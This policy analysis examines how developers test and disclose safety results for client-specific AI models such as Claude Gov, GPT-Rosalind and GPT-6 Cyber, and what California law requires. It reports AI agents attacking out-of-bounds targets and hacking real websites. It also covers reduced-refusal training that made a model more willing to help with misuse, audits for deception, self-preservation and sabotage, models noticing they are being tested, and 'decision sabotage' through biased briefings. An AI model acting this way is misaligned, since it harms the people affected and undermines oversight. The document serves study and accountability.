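The first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber had different safeguards from GPT-5.5 but was not intended to be more capable. In OpenAI's demonstration, the version of GPT-5.5 for vetted security defenders offered only defensive help when asked to try an attack on a live system, while GPT-5.5-Cyber carried out the test. OpenAI paired the more permissive model with stronger identity checks and monitoring for misuse. Its safety depended on how well the checks and monitoring worked, which a hacking score could not measure.

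### What a proportionate retest could include

A retest could begin with a review of the training data, the training method, the client's purpose and the safeguards that will remain. In the chemical manufacturer's case, the data review would have pointed to chemistry as an area to test. For a model trained on laboratory records, the developer would run biology and chemistry tests, with suitable tools, on a version that refuses fewer requests, and might reuse the base model's cyber results. A full assessment would be necessary only if the high estimate reached the next threshold.

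The developer should test refusals in every client version, because harmless-looking training data can weaken them and two runs of the same training can produce different results. The test can be inexpensive; Cao and colleagues used a few hundred requests and had other AI models grade the answers. The developer should test the exact version it will deliver, both with the client's filters and without any, so that the filters don't hide weak refusals in the model itself. Where monitoring or vetting replaces refusals, the developer should test those measures too.

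The behaviour tests should compare the client version with its base model on each behaviour separately, including deception and sabotage. They should use the client's instructions, document formats and tools, since a model may misbehave only in a setting that resembles its training. If the client's material is secret, cleared staff could run the tests, or the client could run them using the developer's methods. If the client version does worse than the base model, the developer can go back to an earlier point in training or change the data.

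Repeating the safeguard tests matters most for models customized to refuse less, especially if their base model is already over a threshold or they will run without the developer's filters. New capability tests matter most for versions trained on large amounts of biology, chemistry or hacking material. Behaviour tests matter most for versions trained on deceptive or harmful examples, and for those that will act on their own in sensitive systems. A version that has learned a bank's house style from a few hundred letters, and whose base model is far below every threshold, may need only the data review, the refusal test and a brief behaviour check.

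## What Anthropic has published about Claude Gov

In June 2025, Anthropic stated that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as all its other models. Its later publications are hard to reconcile with that statement. Anthropic has published alignment results for one version of Claude Gov, made from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it doesn't appear to have published capability results for any version. In February 2026, it disclosed that it was not monitoring how agencies used the models.

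### From contract exceptions to a separate model

In 2024, before it adapted its models for US intelligence agencies, Anthropic offered these agencies Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet through Amazon Web Services and wrote contractual exceptions to its usage policy for a few carefully selected ones. Those selected agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence where the law allowed it, for example to fight human trafficking, expose secret influence or sabotage operations, or give early warning of military activity. The policy's other restrictions still applied, including those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations.

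Anthropic added that the exceptions applied "at present" only to models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), its baseline level of protection. They therefore did not cover models that could give meaningful help with severe threats such as biological weapons, for which Anthropic uses the stronger ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025. A model can refuse to help with a use that a contract allows, and Claude Gov addressed this by changing the model. Agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using it, and only people working in classified environments had access. Anthropic said the models refused less when handling classified information and were better at understanding intelligence and defence documents, at languages and dialects important to national security, and at interpreting complex cybersecurity data.

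The improvement in interpreting cybersecurity data is a gain in ability as well as a change in refusals, so tests of the base model could miss it.

Anthropic said in its announcement that the Claude Gov models "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models". It didn't name the base model, list the tests or give any results.

### The alignment test of the Sonnet 4.5 version

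The first published results came eight months later, in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February. The chapter on sabotage deals mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Anthropic considered its other models no riskier, usually because they had done about as well in alignment tests, were much less capable or had fewer opportunities to cause harm. It briefly assessed the two models to which these reasons applied least. One was a reduced-refusal version of Opus for internal testing, and the other was the main Claude Gov model, a version of Sonnet 4.5 "lightly fine-tuned" to refuse less in classified government settings.

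Anthropic tested Claude Gov with an automated behavioural audit, in which one AI model, the investigator, plays users and sets up situations, and another scores the tested model's behaviour. The investigator was a reduced-refusal version of Claude Opus 4.5. Because of infrastructure limitations, Anthropic used settings similar to those of an earlier audit, a somewhat simpler scaffold, and different comparison models. Anthropic believed these choices didn't significantly weaken the audit for a model of Claude Gov's ability.

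Claude Gov cooperated significantly more often than usual with tasks that would ordinarily count as misuse. Anthropic had intended some of this, but in some cases the cooperation went beyond what it had meant to change. Anthropic suggested that the training to refuse less may have generalized to other requests. That is plausible, since fine-tuning even on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

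Anthropic found little or no change in deception and sabotage. It found slight declines in many traits related to the model's character and welfare, all within the range of its earlier models. Overall, it saw no reason for specific concern about sabotage.

The results are fairly reassuring about deception. The reduced-refusal Opus, which refused almost nothing, showed modest increases in deception, self-preservation and sabotage-related intent, but its scores stayed within the very low range of recent models. Claude Gov's lighter training may have avoided even these small changes. Anthropic compared each of the two models with a different set of other models, so their results are only roughly comparable.

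Anthropic gave no figures for Claude Gov, so a "significantly higher" rate of cooperation with misuse could mean a rise from 2% to 6% of requests or from 20% to 60%. The two increases would have very different consequences for an agency with thousands of users.

Claude Gov also mentioned less often that it might be in a test. Sonnet 4.5 had done this unusually often, so it may have behaved better because it recognized the test. Claude Gov's lower rate doesn't settle this. Anthropic thought its models tend to mention testing when they refuse, so a model that refuses less would also mention testing less. It expected its reduced-refusal Opus to recognize tests about as often as the ordinary version, and attributed Claude Gov's lower rate to fewer refusals as well.

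Claude Gov's audit was narrower than the lightweight check Anthropic suggested elsewhere in the chapter for a new model fine-tuned from the same base as Opus 4.6. That check combined an automated audit, a review of the training data, and SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing. For Claude Gov, Anthropic relied only on the automated audit, arguing that light fine-tuning was unlikely to have changed the other evidence about Sonnet 4.5 much, including evidence about its capabilities and its behaviour during training. This argument is reasonable for a model less capable than Opus 4.6, but a review of the training data might have helped explain why Claude Gov cooperated more than Anthropic intended.

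Anthropic removed text from its account of the misuse finding and from its overall conclusion. In both places, it said it did so to protect intellectual property and didn't mention national security. The missing text may therefore concern its training or testing methods, but readers can't tell how much is missing or whether it would change their view of the results.

Anthropic also did not pursue the misuse finding in that chapter, because the chapter dealt with harm that a model causes by itself. It noted that the finding might be relevant to the risk of people misusing its systems. That risk would naturally belong in the chapter on making known chemical and biological weapons, but that chapter focuses on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4 and has no separate section on other models. One plausible reason is that Anthropic is mainly concerned there with individuals and small groups with limited resources,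 whereas everyone who uses Claude Gov has a security clearance. But people with clearance can still misuse a model, and the audit had found that this one was more likely to help them.

The outside review of the February report didn't cover these results. METR (2026) reviewed only the section on automated research and development.

### Claude Gov in the inventory of models

In an appendix to the February report, Anthropic listed the models it served inside and outside the company. It grouped many of them into categories and gave Claude Gov and other fine-tuned models separate entries:

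| | Claude Gov | Other fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Who trains them | Anthropic | Anthropic, customers or both |
| Most capable base model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Where they run | AWS clouds for Secret and Top Secret work | Anthropic's own service and Amazon Bedrock |
| Use | Varied, by people with at least Secret clearance on accredited networks; not monitored by Anthropic | Limited, generally small-scale |
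| Capabilities | "Presumably similar" to the base models | "Presumably similar" to the base models |
| Alignment | Sonnet 4.5 version roughly in line with ordinary Sonnet 4.5; others "unknown" | "Not evaluated" |

The word "presumably" suggests that Anthropic inferred Claude Gov's capabilities from those of its base models. It published no separate results for Claude Gov on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research or the ability to carry out covert sabotage. It also gave no results for cybersecurity, although it had advertised Claude Gov as better at understanding cybersecurity data.

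The inference is probably sound for the Sonnet 4.5 version. Anthropic already uses reduced-refusal variants to test its general models for dangerous capabilities, and light training to reduce refusals shouldn't make Claude Gov much more capable than such a variant. The inference is weaker for the versions available in June 2025, when Anthropic was advertising better language skills and understanding of specialist material. Anthropic could easily have tested whether cybersecurity training had also improved the models' hacking abilities.

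The entry for other fine-tuned models covers most of the customized versions a bank or manufacturer might buy. Anthropic had not evaluated the alignment of any of them. It had some reason to consider them less risky than Claude Gov, because the strongest model they were based on, Haiku 4.5, didn't need ASL-3 protections and customers used them on a small scale. Anthropic believed that many of the categories in the inventory posed little risk almost regardless of how well aligned the models were.

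But Anthropic warned in the same report that small amounts of fine-tuning "can significantly impact alignment behavior", so it considered a new alignment audit necessary for nearly every new model in wide use. It exempted a very small "patch" if the patch used less than 5% of the computing power spent on fine-tuning the earlier model and there was good reason to expect no substantial change in the relevant behaviour.

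A customer's training might well be that small. The second condition is harder to meet, because somebody has to know what the customer is teaching the model. Still, Anthropic didn't break its own rule by leaving these models untested, since the rule applies only to models in wide use. Anthropic accepted small-scale use before an assessment if people oversaw or monitored any real-world actions the model could take. It didn't state in the inventory whether its customers provided that oversight or monitoring.

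The entry on Claude Gov shows that even a government model could lack a known alignment result. Anthropic called the Sonnet 4.5 version its main Claude Gov model and treated the alignment of the other versions as unknown. It didn't list those versions or disclose whether agencies still used them. The lack of results would matter little if they were old and rarely used, but if an important system still depended on one, the Sonnet 4.5 results would give only limited reassurance.

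### Whether the June 2025 statement holds up

The June 2025 statement is about older versions than the one in the February audit, so the audit can't directly show whether the statement was true at the time. But those older versions are probably among the ones whose alignment Anthropic later called "unknown". If they had gone through the same alignment tests as its public models, Anthropic should have known the results.

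The statement could still be true if "safety testing" meant something narrower. Anthropic may have checked the models for harmful answers and weak safeguards without running a full alignment audit. It may also have meant that the base models had passed every test, though that isn't the natural reading, because the sentence is about the Claude Gov models themselves. Or Anthropic may have run the full tests, but the results weren't available for the inventory, perhaps because they were classified.

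The narrower meaning seems most likely. Anthropic called the February assessment "lightweight" and had not published alignment results for that version before. If it had routinely run the full set of tests on each government version, it would probably have had more to report. The statement may have been accurate about some tests, but "the same" testing suggests more than Anthropic has since documented.

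### Weaker refusals without monitoring

The strongest Claude Gov model now falls outside the 2024 limit on contract exceptions. In February 2026, Anthropic said Sonnet 4 was the most capable of its models with only ASL-2 protections. Sonnet 4.5 is more capable, so it must need ASL-3 protections, as would a version that merely refuses less. Anthropic may have extended the exceptions to ASL-3 models or negotiated new terms with each agency, but it doesn't appear to have announced what replaced the limit.

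ASL-3 protections normally include filters and later monitoring of conversations. Anthropic was not monitoring the use of Claude Gov, and didn't say in the inventory whether the filters ran on classified networks. Requiring a Secret clearance is strict vetting that could justify an exemption from the filters under Anthropic's policy, but it wouldn't let Anthropic find out what the model was doing.

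This affects the uses that the 2024 terms still prohibited, such as disinformation campaigns. If an analyst at one of the agencies asked for help planning one, an ordinary Claude model might refuse. Claude Gov might be more likely to help, because its training weakened some refusals that Anthropic hadn't meant to change. Anthropic would not see the request, so enforcement would depend on the agency's own supervisors and lawyers.

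There are good reasons for such an arrangement. An intelligence agency can't let a private company read classified queries as Anthropic might read those sent to a public chatbot, and the agency may keep its own records of what employees do. But Anthropic's restrictions then depend heavily on the client. Anthropic could see much more of its own employees' work, according to the February report. For more than 90% of them, an AI supervisor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands made through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The supervisor flagged about 10,000 of these a week for further filtering.

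### The condition about 25 technical staff

Anthropic considers governments the second most likely setting for catastrophic sabotage, after the companies that build frontier AI. It is mainly concerned about "decision sabotage", in which a model influences government actions by shaping what officials read. For instance, a model that condenses 40 field reports into each one-page briefing might repeatedly leave out those that support a particular policy. No single briefing would look very suspicious, but the effect over a year could be large.

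Anthropic thought this unlikely, mainly because it had found no consistent tendency in Opus 4.6 to pursue goals of its own. It based its view of how government use might affect the model on "a few very lightweight assessments". It also expected governments to use its models cautiously. Monitoring added only weak protection, although Anthropic thought a model's operators would have a fairly good chance of noticing steps towards catastrophe. It acknowledged that it could see little of how governments used its models, which made realistic testing harder. It was therefore less confident of catching a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted in the model by an adversary.

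The chapter lists circumstances that could undermine its argument unless further investigation resolved them. One is that a new model is used where a sabotage risk clearly applies but fewer than 25 technical staff have "any meaningful visibility" into how it behaves. Claude Gov's use on classified networks may meet this condition.

The answer depends partly on whether the agency's staff are counted along with Anthropic's. Suppose ten Anthropic engineers with clearances can see how an agency's model behaves, and 60 of the agency's technicians can read its logs. If only Anthropic's staff are counted, ten is too few and the argument may lapse. If the agency's staff are included, the total is 70 and the condition isn't met. The real numbers don't appear to be public.

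One reason to count only Anthropic's staff is that the condition comes from a claim about monitoring, and Anthropic describes its own monitoring in the most detail. Another is that Anthropic uses "technical staff" elsewhere in the report for its own employees. If only they count, classified use quite possibly meets the condition, because Anthropic wasn't monitoring it and most of its employees presumably couldn't access the networks.

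The opposite reading is also reasonable. Anthropic refers to staff with visibility into a model "in a setting", which could include the people who run the model there. It also relies on operators to notice sabotage in government. A large agency could easily have 25 such people, although a small secret programme might not. Anthropic could also argue that the list concerns future models and that it had already assessed the Sonnet 4.5 version, or that the risk doesn't "clearly" apply if the agency uses the model only for minor tasks.

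The condition probably does not hold for a well-staffed agency that watches its own system closely, but Anthropic would need the agency's help to confirm this. For a small programme with few technical staff, the condition could hold on either reading if the model influenced important decisions. Anthropic could resolve much of the uncertainty by stating which staff it counts and asking each agency how many it has, which the agency could answer without revealing what the model was for.

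Another circumstance on the list is credible evidence that a major government where Anthropic has deployed Claude relies heavily on an AI system for high-stakes decisions. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon provided some information about such reliance. Anthropic wanted to keep two safeguards in its terms, and Mowshowitz describes it as holding "red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In its statement, Anthropic offered to make the move to another supplier smooth if the Pentagon dropped it, to avoid disrupting "ongoing military planning, operations, or other critical missions".

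This suggests that Claude had a more important role than occasional document work. It is weak evidence of heavy reliance, since a model can help with military planning without influencing decisions much, and a supplier in a dispute has reason to emphasize its importance. But it casts some doubt on Anthropic's assumption that the government uses the model cautiously. If the Pentagon relied heavily on the model, the limited information about Claude Gov's behaviour would be a greater concern.

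### What changed in the August 2026 report

The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) focuses on two newer and stronger models, Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. The section on all other models has no separate heading for Claude Gov, although the February report had one. That section begins on page 75 and the next begins on page 76, so any new alignment results there would have to be very brief.

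Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating, but raised it because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. The change wasn't a finding about Claude Gov, although the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considered still included undermining decisions in major governments.

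The report also expresses less confidence about external use than about most internal use. For most harms that Anthropic could reverse, it describes catastrophe from internal use as "likely to be mitigated", but catastrophe from external use as only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. However, external use is less likely than internal use to cause a catastrophe in the first place, according to the report.

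The Next Web also reports that Anthropic corrected its February rating for chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low". The correction reflects the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters for outside contractors, whose platforms it had left out of the February assessment. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges on those platforms during the gap. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging that would have flagged suspicious exchanges for reviewers.

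Anthropic could investigate because it still had the original conversations. It used another Claude model to read every message people had sent, and that model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the models' safeguards, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clear misuse. Anthropic could do something similar for Claude Gov only if the agency had kept the conversations and let people with the right clearances search them.

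The August report also gives some reason to doubt that operators would notice a misbehaving model. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic did not notice that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during a test, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. It found out only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past records. Although an agency's staff might watch a single important system more closely than Anthropic watched that test, Anthropic missed these incidents on systems it controlled, and it has much less information about what happens on a classified network.

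## What other developers have published about client versions

OpenAI has published test results for several client versions it supplies to vetted groups, sometimes in nearly as much detail as for its public models. It has published much less about the safety of a biology model it made with a single company. For models that customers train themselves, developers mostly describe the tools and general checks, so the public learns little about any finished version.

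A missing report is weak evidence that nobody ran a test, since OpenAI, for example, promises to publish results only for major deployments.

### A biology model for one company

The clearest single-client case is GPT-4b micro, which OpenAI made with Retro Biosciences, a start-up that works on ageing. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025), OpenAI started with a scaled-down version of GPT-4o and trained it further, mostly on protein sequences, with some biological text and data on proteins' three-dimensional structure.

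Retro's scientists used the model to redesign two of the Yamanaka factors, proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. More than 30% of the model's proposed variants of one protein, SOX2, worked better than the natural version, although they differed from it by more than 100 amino acids on average. Traditional screens typically succeed less than 10% of the time.

OpenAI named Retro as the client, described the training data and disclosed that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had invested in Retro. It said the model was not broadly available. It didn't mention safeguards or any assessment of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

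OpenAI may have assessed this internally, or it may have decided that a small model based on GPT-4o was too weak to need assessment. But tests of a general model's biological knowledge wouldn't measure how well a specialized model designs proteins. OpenAI later wrote in its card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 that offensive capabilities "likely require expert sequence-to-function knowledge", an understanding of how a protein's sequence determines what it does. OpenAI had built GPT-4b micro to work on that kind of problem.

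The danger was limited because the model only proposed sequences, and someone still had to make the proteins and test them in cells. OpenAI thought computer tests of protein models had limited value, since a better score may not mean the model is more useful in the laboratory. A good safety assessment might therefore have required laboratory work, which costs far more than a set of questions.

### Life science models for vetted organizations

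OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, in April 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) names Amgen, Moderna and other customers and sets out the conditions of access. It gives scores for research tasks but none for how much the model could help with biological weapons, and doesn't mention a system card.

The next version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, came with a full card in June. OpenAI repeated the base model's biology tests and reported that its Safety Advisory Group had approved the safeguards. On Labwork Bench, which tests whether a model can link changes in a laboratory procedure to their results, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2%, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. This fits the gain on TroubleshootingBench and suggests that the training improved practical laboratory skill in particular.

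OpenAI also published the scores that would concern it on two design tests. For predicting which proteins bind, the threshold was 50%, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 3.1%. For designing DNA sequences, the threshold was an 80% win rate against a freely available method, and the model scored 13.6%.

The safeguards differ considerably from those on the base model. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and relies mainly on vetting its users. Automatic monitors block unsafe answers in real time on OpenAI's widely available flagships, but not on this model. The model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, and OpenAI looks for misuse afterwards. How OpenAI reviews suspicious activity depends partly on the client's setup and what OpenAI can see, so OpenAI might know less about a client on a restricted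 network.

The card gives no refusal rates for malicious requests and no alignment results. OpenAI omitted results from outside biology because the model's other capabilities were comparable to GPT-5.5's and it had received the same safety training. That is a good reason to omit general capability scores but a weaker reason to omit refusal tests, because further training can weaken refusals that the developer didn't mean to change, as it did in Claude Gov. OpenAI states that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 still refuses harmful cyber requests but gives no figure, so readers can't tell whether it does so as reliably as GPT-5.5.

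OpenAI published an addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6 on 30 October. This time it gave cybersecurity and AI self-improvement their own sections and added four biology tests, including one on how coronaviruses enter cells. OpenAI had already widened access in September, when it ended the research preview and opened the series to eligible organizations worldwide. It also offers access to governments and, through *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, to trusted developers of defences against biological threats.

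### Models for vetted security researchers

OpenAI released its first cyber model of 2026, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in April. It published different kinds of evidence for the later ones:

| Model | Purpose of the extra training | Evidence published |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, May | Fewer refusals | A statement that OpenAI did not intend to increase capability significantly |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, June update | Fewer refusals and more skill | A score for reproducing known flaws, compared with GPT-5.5's |
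| GPT-5.6-Cyber, August | Fewer refusals and more skill at certain tasks | A rating below Critical and a test of how often the model complied |
| GPT-6 Cyber, November | More skill, while staying within authorized targets | A system card, a Critical rating, results from an outside laboratory and a test of whether the model stayed in bounds |

OpenAI's announcement of the May version didn't mention a system card or give a capability score. OpenAI described the June update as "more permissive and more capable", according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

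GPT-6 Cyber is the best-documented client version in cybersecurity. OpenAI tested it even though its base model, GPT-6 Astra, already had the highest cyber rating. The most informative results are about how the model behaves.

Riley (2026) explains in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that OpenAI drew on the incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, for a test called ExploitGym Honeypot. The test gives the model a difficult task and surrounds it with services that are easy to hack but outside the permitted targets. GPT-6 Cyber attacked something out of bounds in 0.07% of runs when it had no safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI observed no such attacks when it added the instructions.

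This test resembles the client's actual work, and OpenAI published figures for it, whereas Anthropic published none for its audit of Claude Gov. But OpenAI had specifically trained the model to respect boundaries, so a good result is weak evidence about other problems, such as whether the model deceives its users.

It is less clear how much skill the specialist training added. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on many servers. Of these flaws, 588 were previously unknown. The total was more than five times that of a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol is an older model, so much of the improvement could have come from GPT-6 Astra itself rather than from the specialist training.

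OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra on most cyber tasks, but neither model could get past fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own tests. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long, multi-step tasks, according to Riley. Irregular's comparison suggests a modest gain, concentrated in the long tasks that matter most for a real attack.

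OpenAI first gave the model to selected customers in Daybreak Red, its access tier for offensive-style security work. By default, its API accepted requests only from approved networks. OpenAI planned to extend access to all Daybreak Red customers within weeks. This follows the framework's advice to widen access gradually, although a few weeks may not be long enough to notice a careful abuser.

### Special access and classified use

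Some programmes for vetted users, such as Daybreak Blue, leave the weights unchanged and so don't create client versions. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that this tier removes guardrails outside the model, but GPT-5.6 Sol itself may still refuse requests such as testing an attack on a live system. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to accept more of those requests.

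Google also gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails, through a programme called Fairwind, according to Shao. This is also a matter of access if Google only turned off filters, but the model would count as a client version if Google had retrained it to refuse less.

OpenAI's work for the US military is harder to categorize. In February 2026 it agreed to supply models for classified use. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states that the company runs the models only in the cloud, keeps control of the safeguards and can update the classifiers that check for prohibited uses. Engineers with security clearances help the government, and cleared safety researchers are also involved.

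In its statement, OpenAI doesn't say whether it changed the weights of the Pentagon's models. It promises not to supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. That rules out a model that never refuses, but perhaps not one that has ordinary safety training and refuses fewer military requests. If the Pentagon uses the same weights as everyone else, only the server and contract differ, and the public system card still describes the model. If OpenAI has retrained the weights, the statement includes no test results for that version.

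As OpenAI describes them, these safeguards are stronger than those Anthropic described for Claude Gov, whose use Anthropic did not monitor. OpenAI itself claimed that other developers had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. But it was defending a contract that a competitor had failed to get, and its statement describes planned protections without evidence of how well they work. The agreement excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency. Those agencies would need a new agreement, which could have different terms.

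### Amazon Nova Forge

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, opened a service in December 2025 that lets customers change a model much more deeply than ordinary fine-tuning does. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) explains that customers can start from early checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained Nova model, and mix their own data with data that Amazon selected. AWS says they can retrain all the weights or only a small part of them. VentureBeat's *With Nova Forge AWS gives companies a path* reports that Amazon calls the resulting models "Novellas".

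Early customers included Reddit, Sony, Booking.com and the drug developer Nimbus Therapeutics, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Most of these companies do work that has little to do with the threats in a safety framework. A drug developer's model deserves more attention, since training on its research could improve skills relevant to biological or chemical weapons. Whether training improved those skills in Nimbus's model depends on the data used.

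Amazon has published a severe-risk assessment of one of its general models. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in three areas, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The results can't be assumed to apply to a Novella, because developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests late in training, and a customer who starts from an early checkpoint may get a model that has not yet learned to refuse. A Novella built this way would share an ancestor with the tested model but would not be a light modification of it.

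According to AWS, customers can also adjust the safety and content moderation settings and run the result as a private model on Amazon's Bedrock service. A company that moderates a forum, for example, has a legitimate reason to do this because it needs a model that will read and classify abuse. But a private model has no public users who might notice a problem, and Amazon's framework doesn't specify who must test it. Readers can't tell from a published assessment of Nova Premier whether Amazon, the customer or both tested a Novella.

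### Checks on customers' own fine-tuning

A developer can limit the risk of customer fine-tuning by choosing which models to offer, screening the training data or testing the finished model. The Future of Life Institute tracked the first of these in an indicator that compared eight developers as of November 2025:

| Developer | What customers could fine-tune through a hosted service | Whether the developer had released weights |
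|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | No |
| OpenAI | The GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini | Yes, but not for its flagship |
| Google DeepMind | Several Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models, including 2.5 Pro | Yes, but not for its flagship |
| xAI and Alibaba | None listed | Yes, but not for their flagships |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai | None listed | Yes, including their flagships |

Google stood out because Gemini 2.5 Pro was the flagship the institute used to represent it. Anthropic and OpenAI offered only older or smaller models, a simple precaution because those models are further below the capability thresholds.

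None of the seven developers that had released weights had built in tamper-resistant safeguards, which are protections designed to survive further training.

Several of these entries are now out of date. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, and Microsoft has taken over fine-tuning for GPT-4o. Anthropic's February 2026 inventory included fine-tuned versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, a much newer model than Claude 3 Haiku, although Anthropic may have trained some of them itself. The indicator didn't cover Amazon, and Google's entry predates Gemini 4.

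The institute recorded that Anthropic's and Google's services had safety mitigations "in place", but this doesn't establish that anyone tested the finished models. The institute's evidence for Google was a guide to Gemini's safety settings, so by mitigations it may have meant filters. It recorded no such mitigations for OpenAI, even though OpenAI checks finished models in 13 content categories. The indicator is therefore useful for identifying which models customers could change, but it is poor evidence of what happened after they changed them.

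Screening the training data and testing the finished model catch different problems. A screen for harmful content would miss harmless data that weakens a model's refusals, but OpenAI's automatic tests of the finished model could detect the change. Those tests might pass a model trained on a laboratory's pathogen records, because the model could still refuse everything it should and yet be much better at planning dangerous experiments. A biologist who read a sample of the records would be more likely to spot that risk.

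OpenAI is moving away from customer fine-tuning and releasing more models that it trains itself for vetted groups, which should make testing easier. But a company that wants a model built on its own secret data may turn to a service like Nova Forge, where the customer has more control and the developer may know less about the resulting model.

### Reasons for secrecy and what developers could publish

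Clients have good reasons to keep their models private. A drug company's training data can reveal which diseases it is working on. An intelligence agency may not want to reveal that it has a customized model at all. Publicity can also attract attacks, since thieves would want an account at a company whose model refuses very little.

Some test details are dangerous to publish. The Future of Life Institute notes that Meta, citing security, withheld its step-by-step breakdown of how each threat could happen. Anthropic shared its list of specific, worrying weapons-related capabilities only with selected organizations, including the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum. These decisions concerned general models, but the same arrangement could work for a client version whose results are too sensitive to publish.

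Secrecy doesn't explain every omission. For GPT-4b micro, OpenAI named the client, Retro, and described the kinds of training data and the proteins that Retro redesigned. Saying whether anyone had assessed the model's biological risks would have revealed less about Retro's business than any of these details. OpenAI also named customers for GPT-Rosalind and published clauses from its contract with the Pentagon, so even sensitive clients can agree to some disclosure.

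A developer could usually publish which base model it used, the broad purpose of the training and which tests it repeated. It could also state whether the result crossed a capability threshold and whether filters and monitoring still operate. It could do this without disclosing the client's name, its data or the questions its staff ask. For the chemical manufacturer's model, the entry might read: "Trained for industrial safety; chemistry tests repeated; above the threshold; fewer refusals; filters and monitoring on."

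If even this would identify the client because so few companies could be the client, the developer could report on several versions together. For example, it might report that it supplied nine client versions in six months, repeated biology or chemistry tests on four and turned off filters for two. If the developer had only one secret client, a total would reveal too much, but a reviewer with the right clearance could examine the test records and publicly confirm that the developer had done the tests, without describing the model or its user.

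## What the law requires when a model is modified

Under California law, a large developer must publish a safety report when it supplies a substantially modified frontier model to even one client, but the developer largely decides which modifications are substantial. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The European Union is stricter about testing. If a modification undermines a developer's earlier case for accepting a model's risks, a developer that follows the EU's code of practice must reassess the model before selling the modified version, though it may tell the public little about the result. Clients that fine-tune models themselves almost never take on these duties.

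### California: one client is enough

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, gives the full text. The act defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. If a model is above this limit, a version customized for a client is therefore above it too, even if the extra training was light.

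A foundation model must also have broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible uses. These requirements could exclude some highly specialized versions. A model like GPT-4b micro, which OpenAI trained mostly on protein sequences, might not count as general, whatever its size or potential for harm.

Under California's law, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets "a third party" use, modify or copy the model, or build it into other software. A single bank or security agency is a third party, so supplying it with a model counts as deployment. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) also says the reporting duty applies when a developer makes a model available to a third party. California's definition avoids the uncertainty over the phrase "publicly deployed" in Anthropic's policy.

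The definition of deployment excludes providing a model primarily for development or evaluation. A client that spends two weeks looking for a model's faults could fall under this exception, but one that uses it for daily work would not. By this definition, Anthropic probably deployed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when it gave partners the model so they could secure their software. The earlier access through a research programme is harder to classify.

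A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report includes the release date, intended uses and general restrictions on use. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card with this information is sufficient.

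California's definition of catastrophic risk is narrower for hacking than for weapons. In both cases, the harm from a single incident must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help with a biological weapon can qualify even if a person directs every step. A cyberattack qualifies only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a developer might not cover the risk from a hacking model whose users closely supervise each attack.

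### Who decides what is substantial

The legislature didn't define "substantially modified". Instead, a large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to require a report. It must then follow that framework or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

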